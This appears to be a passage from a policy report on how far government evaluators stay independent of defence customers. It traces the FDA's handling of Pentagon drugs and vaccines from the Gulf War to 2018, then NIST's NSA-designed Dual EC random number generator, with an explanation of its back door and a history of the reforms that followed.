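The records for botulinum toxoid were worse. The plan the Pentagon had filed with the FDA required an entry in each recipient's permanent immunisation record. The Army had made no entries because, as it told an FDA official who asked in 1997, "which units received the vaccine was, and remains, classified." The doses the Pentagon said it had given and returned did not add up to the number it had shipped, and it had kept no record of any it destroyed.

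Officials gave different reasons for the secrecy. The Pentagon told the advisory committee that it had wanted to limit what Iraq knew about American defences. Robert Belihar, the chief surgeon of Central Command, which ran the war, said that the pattern of vaccinations might have revealed how commanders planned to use their troops. These reasons could justify secrecy before a battle, but they don't explain why the list of units had to stay secret six years later, or why medics had no secure way to record a dose for a soldier's future doctors. Some medics used codes such as "vaccine A", and others did not know what to do with an entry that looked classified.

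A 1987 memorandum between the FDA and the Pentagon provided for classified drug trials, and under it the FDA kept staff with security clearances to review them. The clearances did not help with the vaccine, because most of the records the staff would have needed did not exist.

Even the consent waiver for the vaccine rested on a false assumption, that troops could not be given a choice. Central Command let them refuse because it had too little vaccine for everyone and was uneasy about compelling people to take it. As far as the Pentagon could reconstruct, it wasn't told about this until the fighting had stopped. The FDA pointed out that if commanders could offer a choice, skipping consent was no longer justified. Doctors should have obtained consent formally, but the Pentagon could not find the signed forms.

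These gaps still mattered in 2008. That year, Medical Xpress' *Gulf War research panel finds 1 in 4 veterans suffers from illness* reported that a panel set up by Congress had concluded that at least one in four Gulf War veterans had an illness caused by toxic exposure, including to pesticides and the anti-nerve-gas drug pyridostigmine. Lynn Goldman, a professor of environmental health, was not convinced. She told the Los Angeles Times, in *Panel says vaccine, pesticides caused Gulf War syndrome*, that researchers needed better records of where people had been and what they had been exposed to. The panel may have been right about pyridostigmine, but with proper records, researchers could have tested this far more directly by comparing the health of soldiers who took the drug with that of similar soldiers who did not.

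The Pentagon said it had learned from the experience. In Bosnia in 1996 it offered troops an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, this time with consent. Congressional auditors then checked the permanent records of 588 recipients and found no entry for 141 of them (24 percent). An Army briefing also described the vaccine as "very safe and very effective", although the study was supposed to test whether that was true.

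The FDA's explanation was that the officials who made promises to it did not control the commanders who had to keep those promises. That seems right, and it applies to any evaluator that grants permission on conditions a large organisation must meet later. However, the FDA was slow to act on it. The advisory committee thought both agencies had responded to the threat in an orderly way in 1990, but it criticised the FDA for failing to devise something better in the five years after the war.

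### The president takes over the waiver

In May 1996 Public Citizen and two veterans' groups asked the FDA to repeal the rule. When the FDA invited comments the following year, 119 of the 134 it received also favored repeal. Two, including one from the Pentagon, supported keeping the rule as it was.

Congress acted before the FDA had decided. Since October 1998, only the president has been able to waive consent for troops taking part in a military operation. To do so, the president must find that consent is not feasible, is contrary to the soldier's best interests, or is not in the interests of national security. The president must apply the FDA's criteria when judging feasibility and best interests, but the statute provides no criteria for national security.

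This resembles the Computer Security Act of 1987, under which only the president could overrule a NIST standard and had to tell Congress. In both cases Congress gave an awkward power to the president, whom voters can hold responsible. The change was partly a relief for the FDA, which no longer had to vouch for a military judgement it could not check. But soldiers lost a decision-maker outside the chain of command, because the defense secretary now makes the request to the president, who is commander-in-chief.

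The FDA replaced its rule in October 1999 with criteria that appear to address the earlier failures. The defense secretary must certify that the Pentagon can track each dose from the supplier to the soldier, and that every soldier will receive an information sheet. The review board must include at least three people from outside the federal government, and the Pentagon must send the board's minutes with its request. A public notice must follow each waiver as soon as practicable and "consistent with classification requirements".

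### The Animal Rule

The FDA also went after the cause of the problem, which was that it had no way to approve a medicine that nobody could ethically test on people. The FDA proposed a solution on the same day that it replaced the waiver rule, and adopted it in 2002. The Animal Rule lets it approve a medicine against a lethal or permanently disabling substance on the basis of animal studies of effectiveness, if four conditions hold:

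- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the medicine prevents it.
- The medicine works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that is well enough understood.
- The studies measure something that matters to people, usually survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data on how animals and people absorb and respond to the medicine allow the FDA to choose an effective human dose.

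The developer must still test safety in people. It must also study the medicine's effectiveness in people if an attack ever makes that possible.

In February 2003, pyridostigmine became the first product approved this way, for military use against soman. Troops could now receive it for that purpose without a presidential waiver. The drug's effect on people exposed to soman was still an inference, much as it had been in 1991. But this time the FDA had changed its standard in public, for every developer, after inviting comments, and it had had years instead of days to examine the drug. If a defence customer needs a different standard, changing it this way is much better than making an exception on the eve of a war.

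### The anthrax vaccine

Anthrax usually infects people through the skin, but a weapon would spread spores for people to inhale, and inhalation anthrax is far deadlier. The government licensed a vaccine in 1970, and from 1998 the Pentagon ordered troops, mostly those serving in the Middle East, to take it. *Court ruling again stops anthrax shots for US soldiers*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that more than a million people had to get the shots and that some who refused were punished or forced out of the military.

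The licence did not mention inhalation anthrax. The main human evidence came from a 1950s trial of an earlier version of the vaccine among workers at mills that processed goat hair. The earlier vaccine reduced anthrax of all kinds by 92.5 percent, but only five people at the mills caught the inhaled form. None of the five had been vaccinated, but five cases are too few to be strong evidence that the vaccine prevented inhalation anthrax. An expert panel reviewing old vaccines for the FDA concluded that the licensed vaccine was safe and effective, but said it could not properly assess protection against inhaled spores. The FDA published the panel's findings as a proposal in 1985 but did not finish the process.

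Six service members and civilian contractors sued the Pentagon and the FDA in March 2003, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. They argued that the anthrax vaccine was investigational when the military used it against inhalation anthrax, so the Pentagon needed either their consent or a presidential waiver. Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed on 22 December and ordered a halt to compulsory shots in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* (2003). He said that the US should not use soldiers as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs" (quoted in CIDRAP's *Judge orders DoD to stop requiring anthrax shots*, 2003).

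Eight days later the FDA issued a final rule declaring the vaccine safe and effective "regardless of the route of exposure" (CIDRAP, *FDA says anthrax vaccine prevents inhalational anthrax*, 2003). In *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, Sullivan (2004) called the timing "arguably highly suspicious". But the rule removed the basis for the injunction, so the judge lifted it in January, and the Pentagon ordered compulsory vaccination to resume at once (CIDRAP, *DoD resumes anthrax shots after judge lifts ban*, 2004).

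The plaintiffs won again in October 2004, when Judge Sullivan annulled the FDA's decision because the public had not had a proper chance to comment on it. In the 1985 proposal, a panel said that it could not assess protection against inhaled anthrax, so readers had no reason to send evidence against the opposite conclusion. Sullivan did not find that the vaccine was ineffective.

The Pentagon then turned to a new power, emergency use authorisation, which Congress had created in its general form only that July. In a declared emergency, the FDA can allow an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than approval requires. In return, people generally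 have the right to refuse the product, although the president can waive that right for the military.

In January 2005 the anthrax vaccine became the first product to receive such an authorisation. Troops could decline it without punishment. In April the judge changed his injunction to permit voluntary shots (JURIST, 2005). The Pentagon later estimated that about half of those offered the vaccine turned it down.

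Meanwhile the FDA reopened its proposal for 90 days of public comment. In December 2005 it again concluded that the vaccine worked against every form of anthrax. The Pentagon announced a return to compulsory shots in October 2006. A new lawsuit against the FDA's decision failed in the district court in 2008 and on appeal in 2009.

### Deference or a slow review?

The FDA insisted that its December 2003 decision had nothing to do with the lawsuit, according to Salon's *Blocking the shot* (2004). That is hard to believe. The agency had left the proposal unfinished for 18 years, then finished it over the Christmas holidays, eight days after a court ruled that leaving it unfinished was a problem. The decision also answered the judge's objection exactly.

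The FDA had also appeared to accommodate the Pentagon earlier, in March 1997, when the Pentagon asked whether the licence covered inhalation anthrax. Within about ten days Michael Friedman, the FDA's lead deputy commissioner, replied that this interpretation was not inconsistent with the label, though he acknowledged how little evidence there was. Friedman was willing to criticise the Pentagon, and four months later he signed the letter criticising its Gulf War records. But his reply on anthrax, made without any public process, gave the Pentagon what it needed for a compulsory programme.

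However, the FDA cannot have started work on 22 December. Its rule covered a whole class of old bacterial vaccines, including those against diphtheria and tetanus, and staff must have drafted most of it earlier. The lawsuit had also been running for nine months, which gave the FDA plenty of time to foresee the problem. The Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, had concluded in 2002 that the vaccine protected people against inhaled anthrax, partly on the basis of animal studies. The FDA reached the same conclusion in 2005 after hearing from its critics.

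Most likely, the review was genuine and the lawsuit determined when it ended. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the FDA distorted its scientific judgement, but fairly strong evidence that it arranged its work around the Pentagon's legal needs. The long delay may be the more serious failing, because an evaluator can help a powerful customer by leaving an inconvenient question unanswered. From 1998 to 2003, the Pentagon compelled people to take the vaccine while the FDA had still not finished its proceeding on what the vaccine protected against.

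The court's intervention changed the process more than the result. It gave troops a choice for about two years and let critics put their evidence on the record before the FDA made its final decision. The hurried decision had been rejected in court, but the final one was upheld.

### The 2017 compromise

The next dispute was over freeze-dried plasma for treating bleeding. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, contains proteins that help blood clot, but frozen plasma is hard to carry and thaw near a battlefield. Medics can prepare the freeze-dried version in a few minutes by adding water. The French military had used it for years, and some American special operations troops carried it as an investigational product, but the FDA had not approved it for general use. Emergency authorisation was little help because Congress had designed it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats rather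 than bullets and bombs.

In 2017 the negotiators on the annual defence bill included a clause that would have let the defence secretary authorise unapproved medical products for troops in an emergency. The FDA, then led by Scott Gottlieb, objected, as did members of the congressional committees that oversee it. They did not want a second authority for judging medicines within the department that wanted to use them. The Pentagon's supporters reasonably complained that slow review also causes deaths, since some soldiers bleed to death while waiting for a product and its safety data do not include them.

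Congress passed the defence bill with the clause in it, and then passed a second bill that repealed the clause. President Trump signed both on 12 December 2017. The second became Public Law 115-92, which made two main changes:

- The FDA can now issue an emergency authorisation for other threats that pose a specific and imminently life-threatening risk to US forces, which covers ordinary battlefield wounds.
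- The Pentagon can ask the FDA to speed up its work on a product. The FDA then has to offer more advice and involve senior staff. It must also review the Pentagon's products with it twice a year, and meet quarterly about vaccines, blood products and similar priorities.

The FDA authorised the French plasma for military emergencies in July 2018. In November the two agencies signed a memorandum setting out how they would work together under the law.

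The Pentagon gained influence over the order in which the FDA does its work, but the FDA kept the decision on approval. That division is sensible, though it carries some risk. Reviewers who meet with the Pentagon every few months and help plan its studies may find it harder to reject its products. But companies that make medicines for civilians have similar meetings, and the Pentagon has no vote on the result. The 1989 memorandum between NIST and the NSA gave the NSA much more influence, because a disagreement was enough to stop a project.

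### The five questions

On the five questions about independence, the FDA did better than NIST had, but not on all of them.

1. Who sets the standard? Congress and the FDA, although the 1990 waiver rule followed the Pentagon's proposal closely. Mendez's letter suggested five limits on waivers, and all five appear in the rule in some form. Since 1998 a president has also been able to waive consent on national security grounds, to which the FDA's criteria do not apply.
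2. Who judges a product against it? The FDA, in every episode. But it relied on the Pentagon to describe the threat and to carry out the conditions, and those were the parts that went wrong in the Gulf.
3. Who may publish? The FDA published its rules, its reasons and eventually its criticism of the Pentagon, and apparently needed nobody's permission. It could not publish what the military had classified or never written down.
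4. Who outside can check? Judges could review the FDA's decisions, and did so even when the subject was military. Scientists could examine the evidence on the anthrax vaccine. Nobody could check what had happened to the troops who took pyridostigmine, because no amount of declassification can recover a record that was never made.
5. Who else uses the results? Military commanders. When the FDA approves a product for a particular use, the consent requirement for investigational medicines no longer applies, and the military can punish a soldier who refuses an order to take it. A drug company wants approval so that it can sell a medicine to people who are free to decline. The Pentagon wanted it partly so that they could not.

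## 2004–2013: Dual EC, a NIST standard designed by the NSA

In the early 2000s, the NSA offered NIST Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption. The FDA had its own reviewers to judge the pharmacology of medicines the Pentagon wanted, but NIST relied on the NSA for expertise in the branch of mathematics that Dual EC used. NIST made Dual EC a standard in June 2006 and stood by it until September 2013, although cryptographers had found two serious faults before the standard came out. One fault meant that whoever had chosen two fixed values in the standard might be able to read the messages it protected.

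### What a random number generator does

A computer that encrypts messages needs numbers that nobody else can guess. Some of these become secret keys. Others are nonces, which two computers exchange openly at the start of a connection. Each nonce has to be new.

Real randomness is scarce inside a computer, so software collects a little from unpredictable physical events and stretches it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. When a program asks for random bits, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including any used to make encryption keys, and so can get those keys without breaking the cipher.

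A safe random number generator must prevent anyone from working out its internal state from its output. This matters in practice because the same generator often produces a public nonce and, a moment later, a secret key.

### How Dual EC works

Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions (x, y) to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In cryptography, x and y are whole numbers and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. Adding any two points on the curve by a fixed rule gives another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ.

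A computer can quickly calculate sQ from s and Q, even when s is enormous. Finding s from Q and sQ is the discrete logarithm problem, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer solve it in a practical time on a curve as large as the standard's.

The standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. If s is the current state and x( ) means "the x-coordinate of", then:

output = x(sQ)

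next state = x(sP)

Someone who sees the output cannot work out s, so the generator looks safe. But on this curve P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. For anyone who knows d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The attacker takes an output, finds the point sQ that it came from, and multiplies it by d. The x-coordinate of the result is the next state, so the attacker never has to find s.

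An outsider who wants d must solve the discrete logarithm problem. But whoever chooses the points can pick d first and use it to calculate one point from the other. This gives them a back door, even though the two points look ordinary.

A small example of the attack uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the point Q = (5, 1) and the secret d = 3. Doubling a point (x, y) starts with the slope (3x² + 2)/(2y), which for Q is 77/2. Modulo 17, 77 is 9 and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, so the slope is 9 × 9 = 81 ≡ 13. The new x-coordinate is 13² − 2 × 5 = 159 ≡ 6, and the new y-coordinate is 13 × (5 − 6) − 1 = −14 ≡ 3. So 2Q = (6, 3), and adding Q once more gives P = 3Q = (10, 6).

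Suppose the victim's state is 2. The generator then produces:

| State s | Output x(sQ) | Next state x(sP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 16 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 |

The attacker sees only the first output, 6, perhaps because the victim sent it as a nonce. Putting x = 6 into the curve's equation gives y² = 230, which is 9 modulo 17, so y is 3 or 14. The attacker triples the point (6, 3) and gets (16, 13), so the next state is 16. Running the generator from that state gives 10 and 0. If the victim used those numbers as keys, the attacker now has them. Choosing (6, 14) would also have worked, because it triples to (16, 4), which has the same x-coordinate.

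Anyone could find d on a curve this small by trying a few multiples of Q, but the main curve in the standard has about 2^256 points, or roughly 10^77.

The real generator also drops 16 of the 256 bits in each output, so the attacker has to try 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. About half are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. For each of the others, the attacker calculates what the generator would produce next and compares that with the actual output. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues ran this search in about 3.7 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014).

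### How the NSA's points entered the standard

NIST came to the subject through a committee that writes standards for American banks. The committee had begun work on random numbers in 1998 but got little done at first. John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who edited much of the standard, told a NIST advisory board in December 2013 (*800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*) that most of the people working on the project were NIST and NSA employees by the time it picked up in about 2003. Most academics couldn't read the committee's drafts because they were not freely available, so NIST prepared a free version in parallel, Special Publication 800-90. It offered four generators, two from NIST and two from the NSA.

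A reader could not easily tell that Dual EC came from the NSA. NSA employees attended NIST's public workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. It was at least a hundred times slower than the alternatives, and Johnson said it offered "increased assurance" in return. The published standard listed two authors, Kelsey and Elaine Barker, both of NIST.

The United States also promoted Dual EC internationally. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same P and Q. ISO's final standard, published in 2005, also included Dual EC, according to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), which draws on NIST files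 released under the Freedom of Information Act.

Those files include an internal draft with Kelsey's notes to his colleagues. He wrote "here's the limit of my competence" beside a section on generators of this type, and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist could look it over. After a paragraph recommending Dual EC to designers who wanted to be very conservative, he added, "I'm really blowing smoke here." Kelsey was right to mark what he did not understand, but NIST turned for help to the agency that had designed the algorithm.

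On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Whoever held that private key could easily calculate d.

The designers could have generated Q more safely by putting a published string of text through a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles its input unpredictably, and using the result as the x-coordinate. Nobody could have steered the result towards a point with a known d, and anyone could have checked it by repeating the calculation. Johnson mentioned the idea of generating Q by a standard public method in his email, but wrote that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey forwarded the email to a colleague, and said ten years later that he had not understood its significance at the time.

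By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had worked out the back door in Dual EC and applied for a patent on ways to exploit and avoid it. The US patent office asked the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, whether the application should be secret. The department recommended against secrecy, and the full text became public in July 2006, but almost nobody noticed it until 2013. Brown later said that he had wanted the possibility of a back door to be publicly known, "at first quietly", and had expected the committees to drop the default points once others publicised it.

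Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, raised the same problem with the bank committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way". The agency wanted devices that already used those points to qualify for government certification, and it thought other users could reasonably generate their own.

The NSA's answer contained nothing that NIST could check. Even if it was true, it was not reassuring, because a "secure" procedure could mean either that the NSA had destroyed d or that it was keeping d safe.

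As a compromise, NIST added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but advised them to use the NSA's "to avoid using potentially weak points". *The basic back door* (2014), a page by researchers who studied the standard, also quotes a rule that products seeking FIPS 140-2 certification had to use the listed points. Companies need that certification to sell encryption to federal agencies, so a company that protected itself from the back door would lose its government customers. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever generated their own points.

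### The bias that NIST left in

The other fault was a measurable bias in Dual EC's outputs, like that of a die that favours certain numbers. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing this in March 2006. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved on his result and called the generator insecure.

Gjøsteen thought the practical effect was modest. But a random number generator should at least produce outputs that look random, and the other three generators in the draft did. The obvious repair was to drop more bits from each output, which would also have closed the back door. Dropping half of the 256 bits, for example, would have left the attacker 2^128 candidates to try, far more than any computer could.

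The NSA argued that the repair was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the episode in 2014 for NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He suggested that the NSA might have argued this because of the repair's side effect on the back door. NIST staff told the same inquiry that the Defense Department was already using Dual EC as originally specified, and that they had thought a back door unlikely.

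Gjøsteen's paper arrived after the deadline for comments, 1 February 2006. Its lateness is a poor excuse, since NIST acted on comments it received from a company on 3 February and from Johnson on 31 March. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, criticised his own side more bluntly, saying that the editing committee had ignored or minimised outside feedback.

### Two events in 2007

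In March 2007 NIST revised Dual EC in a way that helped anyone who held d. The standard let a program mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the state. In the 2006 version, if h is a scrambled form of that data and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit:

next state = x((s ⊕ h)P)

The attacker can calculate sP, but has no obvious way to get from there to (s ⊕ h)P, even knowing h. Extra data therefore blocked the back door for programs that took only one block of output at a time. The 2007 version added a step right after each output, replacing s with s′ = x(sP). The extra data now went into s′, which the attacker could calculate:

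next state = x((s′ ⊕ h)P)

All that remained was to guess h, and a program's clock is not hard to guess.

NIST said it made the change to protect the most recent output from a thief who stole the state. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a page by researchers who compared the two versions, points out that NIST could have done this with less computation by producing the output before updating the state. They theorize that NIST had added the extra data without knowing about the back door, and that the NSA then persuaded it to make the change, but they say the purpose is unclear. The change is weak evidence of a plot, partly because none of the attacks researchers later carried out on real software depended on it.

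That August, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow issued a public warning in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main summer conference. They showed that whoever had generated P and Q could predict everything Dual EC produced. They were careful not to accuse NIST of deliberately planting a back door. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of Wired not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

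NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'" and would not withdraw the algorithm. This was a strange test, because a competent owner of d would leave no evidence. A NIST employee later told Felten's panel that the staff had asked whether there was a trapdoor when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

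Most academic cryptographers assumed that nobody would use something so slow and so suspect, and lost interest.

### September 2013

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described the "SIGINT Enabling" project, which cost about $250 million a year and aimed to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception side of the NSA's work. The New York Times reported that the NSA had written a 2006 NIST standard containing a fatal weakness, and had privately called the effort to push it internationally "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual EC, but it almost certainly meant that standard, because it mentioned that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007.

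That month, NIST told users to stop using Dual EC and began the process that led to its removal. Cryptographers, who had dismissed the algorithm, then checked NIST's list of certified products and found it in more than 50 of them. Those products did not necessarily have it switched on. But RSA Security, one of the best-known encryption companies, had made it the default in its BSAFE software library, which other companies built into their own products.

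In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes RSA's response as less than a clear denial. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the company's encryption customers were increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC as the default had helped it meet certification requirements. That explains why RSA included Dual EC, but it is a weaker explanation for the default, since NIST had approved three other, much faster generators in the same document. None of this shows that RSA knew about a back door when it made the deal, though it had good reason to look for one after August 2007.

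### How easily could someone use the back door?

The basic attack needs about 30 consecutive bytes of output, and real software may not reveal that much, so Checkoway and colleagues tested four libraries that use TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends some random bytes unencrypted, then uses more random bytes to create a secret key.

The researchers did not know d for the standard's points. They replaced Q in each library with a point whose d they knew, recorded some connections, and tried to decrypt them. Their results show what someone who knew the real d could have done, but do not show that anyone knew it. The times are the longest the attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

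| Library and situation | Values to try, at most | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C and C++ | 2 million | 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 4.3 billion | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using earlier connections | 4.3 billion | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, using one connection | 14 billion | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the exact time unknown | 1.1 million | 1 second |
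| OpenSSL (repaired), process number also unknown | 34 billion | 83 minutes |

Small programming choices account for most of the differences. The C version of BSAFE saved leftover random bytes for the next request, so a server's first messages always contained a complete block of output. The Java version revealed only 28 bytes in a row, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16. OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and the program's process ID. Testing each guess at these values takes little computation, but every unknown bit of the counter doubles the work.

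The electricity to attack one connection would typically have cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar, unless the connection used OpenSSL. An agency could also have recorded traffic and decrypted it years later.

The number of people exposed was probably much smaller than these times suggest. Dual EC was the default only in the two RSA libraries. OpenSSL's certified version crashed whenever anyone turned Dual EC on, a bug that certification had missed, so perhaps nobody ever used Dual EC in that version. The researchers scanned the internet for a distinctive string that the Java version of BSAFE sends, and found it on only a few hundred of the millions of servers that answered. The C version doesn't send this string by default, so the scan could not count the servers running it, which were the most at risk.

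In 2008 Margaret Salter of the NSA and Eric Rescorla, a consultant, drafted an addition to TLS called "Extended Random", which would have let each side send more random data unencrypted. It would have cut the work of attacking a server running the Java library by a factor of about 65,000. Salter and Rescorla wrote that the Defense Department wanted the public random values to be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues found no sound reason for this, because a server that produced a billion billion values of the existing length would have almost no chance of repeating one. The internet's standards body never adopted the proposal. The Java library contained code for it, switched off, and the researchers had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it on.

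### The Juniper break-in

The clearest harm appears to have come from someone other than the NSA. Organisations including parts of the US government used Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the internet. On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" that could let an attacker decrypt those links.

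Juniper had added Dual EC to the devices' operating system in October 2008. The company used its own Q, not the NSA's, and said in 2013 that it also passed the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw bytes that the attack needs. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran, because a change to a counter in the 2008 release made the software skip the loop containing it.

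The same release lengthened the devices' public nonces from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, so the old length would have prevented it. Another change made devices usually generate a connection's nonce before its secret key, which let an attacker decrypt a connection without having seen any others. From 2008, anyone who knew d for Juniper's Q could therefore have read much of the traffic. Nobody outside Juniper knew how the company had chosen that Q.

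In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. The only other thing the intruder needed to change was the expected answer in a built-in self-test. Juniper distributed the intruder's point in its official updates for about three years. No test of the devices' output could have revealed the switch, because the numbers look the same whichever Q is used.

To check their reading of the code, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded traffic. The laboratory that certified the software for the government had not noticed that the second generator never ran.

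Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. The company promised to remove Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' findings. By 2018 it had still not explained why it had adopted Dual EC, despite a congressional hearing.

The case undermines the best argument for a secret government back door, which is that only the government can open it. The NSA calls this NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Juniper's software already used Dual EC, so the intruder could get their own d by changing one number, without having to steal the original d or solve a hard mathematical problem.

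### What is documented and what is inferred

Emails, drafts and NIST's later accounts show that the NSA designed Dual EC, supplied the points P and Q, opposed a safer way of choosing Q, and argued against a repair that would have closed the back door. Mathematically, whoever chose the points could have kept d. The leaked documents show that the NSA had a programme to weaken standards.

The claim that the NSA kept d is an inference, since nobody has published the number or produced a message that the NSA decrypted with it. The New York Times wrote only that the classified memos "appear to confirm" the suspicion. Felten thought a trapdoor was "highly likely", and in 2015 Kelsey still described it as something the NSA "is alleged" to have done.

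Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive side until 2011, gave a different account in May 2014. He said that the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use, had expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and had told NIST to let others use any points they liked. He also challenged critics to generate their own points and demonstrate the attack in real life, and said that nobody had done so. Checkoway and colleagues had published that demonstration the month before. Elsewhere George wrote that he had never heard of a "proven weakness" linked to the NSA, "just innuendo". *The NSA, NIST and the AMS*, a post on a mathematics blog, quotes and criticizes the passage, and points out that it is not a denial.

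George's account fits the Defense Department's early use of Dual EC and the NSA's offer to let others choose their own points. But it does not explain why Johnson could not talk about a safer Q, or why the NSA would pay a company to make Dual EC the default for customers who were supposed to find it too slow. A deliberate back door explains all of this and is much more likely.

Outsiders also cannot meet the demand for proof. With DES, cryptographers could eventually test the suspicious tables against the designers' rules and see that they were strong. With Dual EC, no one can tell from P and Q whether anyone kept d, and the NSA classified the only records that might settle the question.

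In 2005, NIST could have recommended a new Q generated from a public formula and kept the NSA's Q as an option for devices that already used it. This would have protected everyone else whether or not the NSA was honest.

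## 2013–2026: how NIST tried to regain trust in its cryptography

In November 2013, two months after newspapers published the leaked NSA documents, NIST began reviewing how it made cryptographic standards. Removing Dual EC was easier than restoring trust in NIST's other standards. The NSA had helped write many of them, and people outside the government now had reason to question them all.

### The 2014 review

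NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to recruit technical experts. The committee chose seven: Vint Cerf of Google, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Ellen Richey of Visa, Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, and the cryptographers Bart Preneel of KU Leuven and Ron Rivest of MIT. Federal law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one.

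The experts held two conference calls and a day-long meeting at NIST, which nobody from the NSA attended. NIST gave them summaries of 24 of its cryptographic publications and copies of its agreements with the NSA. John Kelsey, who had edited much of the standard containing Dual EC, explained what had gone wrong. But the experts did not see the original emails. NIST was still clearing its internal messages for release, and the NSA was reviewing its correspondence with NIST, a process NIST said it could not control.

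The review therefore relied largely on NIST's own account. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith. Preneel found the explanation plausible, but wrote that he lacked the information to decide whether NIST had been complicit in introducing a back door. The files NIST released, in which Kelsey admitted to colleagues that he was out of his depth, fit negligence much better than complicity.

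The experts traced the failure to fairly ordinary weaknesses. NIST lacked a specialist in elliptic curves and had taken material from the bank committee's standard without checking all of it. Felten pointed out that such committees run on compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one determined backer. Critics had raised the same problems several times, and NIST kept no clear record of its responses.

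The advisory committee recommended more openness, more cryptographers and, where appropriate, open competitions. It said NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess that advice, on its own or with outside cryptographers, and reject it when necessary.

Applied strictly, the 2014 rule would have delayed NIST in acting on some good advice. In the 1990s NIST changed its Secure Hash Algorithm at the NSA's suggestion, and the NSA never released its reasons. The change made the algorithm stronger, but Rivest wasn't sure that anyone at NIST had known why. Under the rule, NIST should have waited until it could check the advice. That delay would have been worth accepting, because NIST had no other way to tell the NSA's good advice from its bad.

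### How far to separate the agencies

All seven experts wanted NIST to make its own decisions, but they disagreed about how close it should stay to the NSA. Lipner thought NIST should keep seeking the NSA's advice freely, and take the dispute to the White House if the NSA pressed it to compromise a standard. Richey opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's mission. She suggested controls that companies use for conflicts of interest, such as recording the NSA's part in a project, having someone independent review the NSA's contributions, and excluding the agency from final decisions about those contributions.

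Preneel thought that, ideally, the law should not require NIST to coordinate with the NSA at all. Rivest wanted all communications between the two agencies about standards to be in writing and public. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA which existing standards would be unacceptable if everyone knew what the NSA knew. If the NSA refused to answer, NIST should replace every standard to which the NSA had contributed significantly, unless outside cryptographers accepted a proof that the standard was secure. He suggested that NIST, which had "just a handful" of cryptographers, have a team of about 40.

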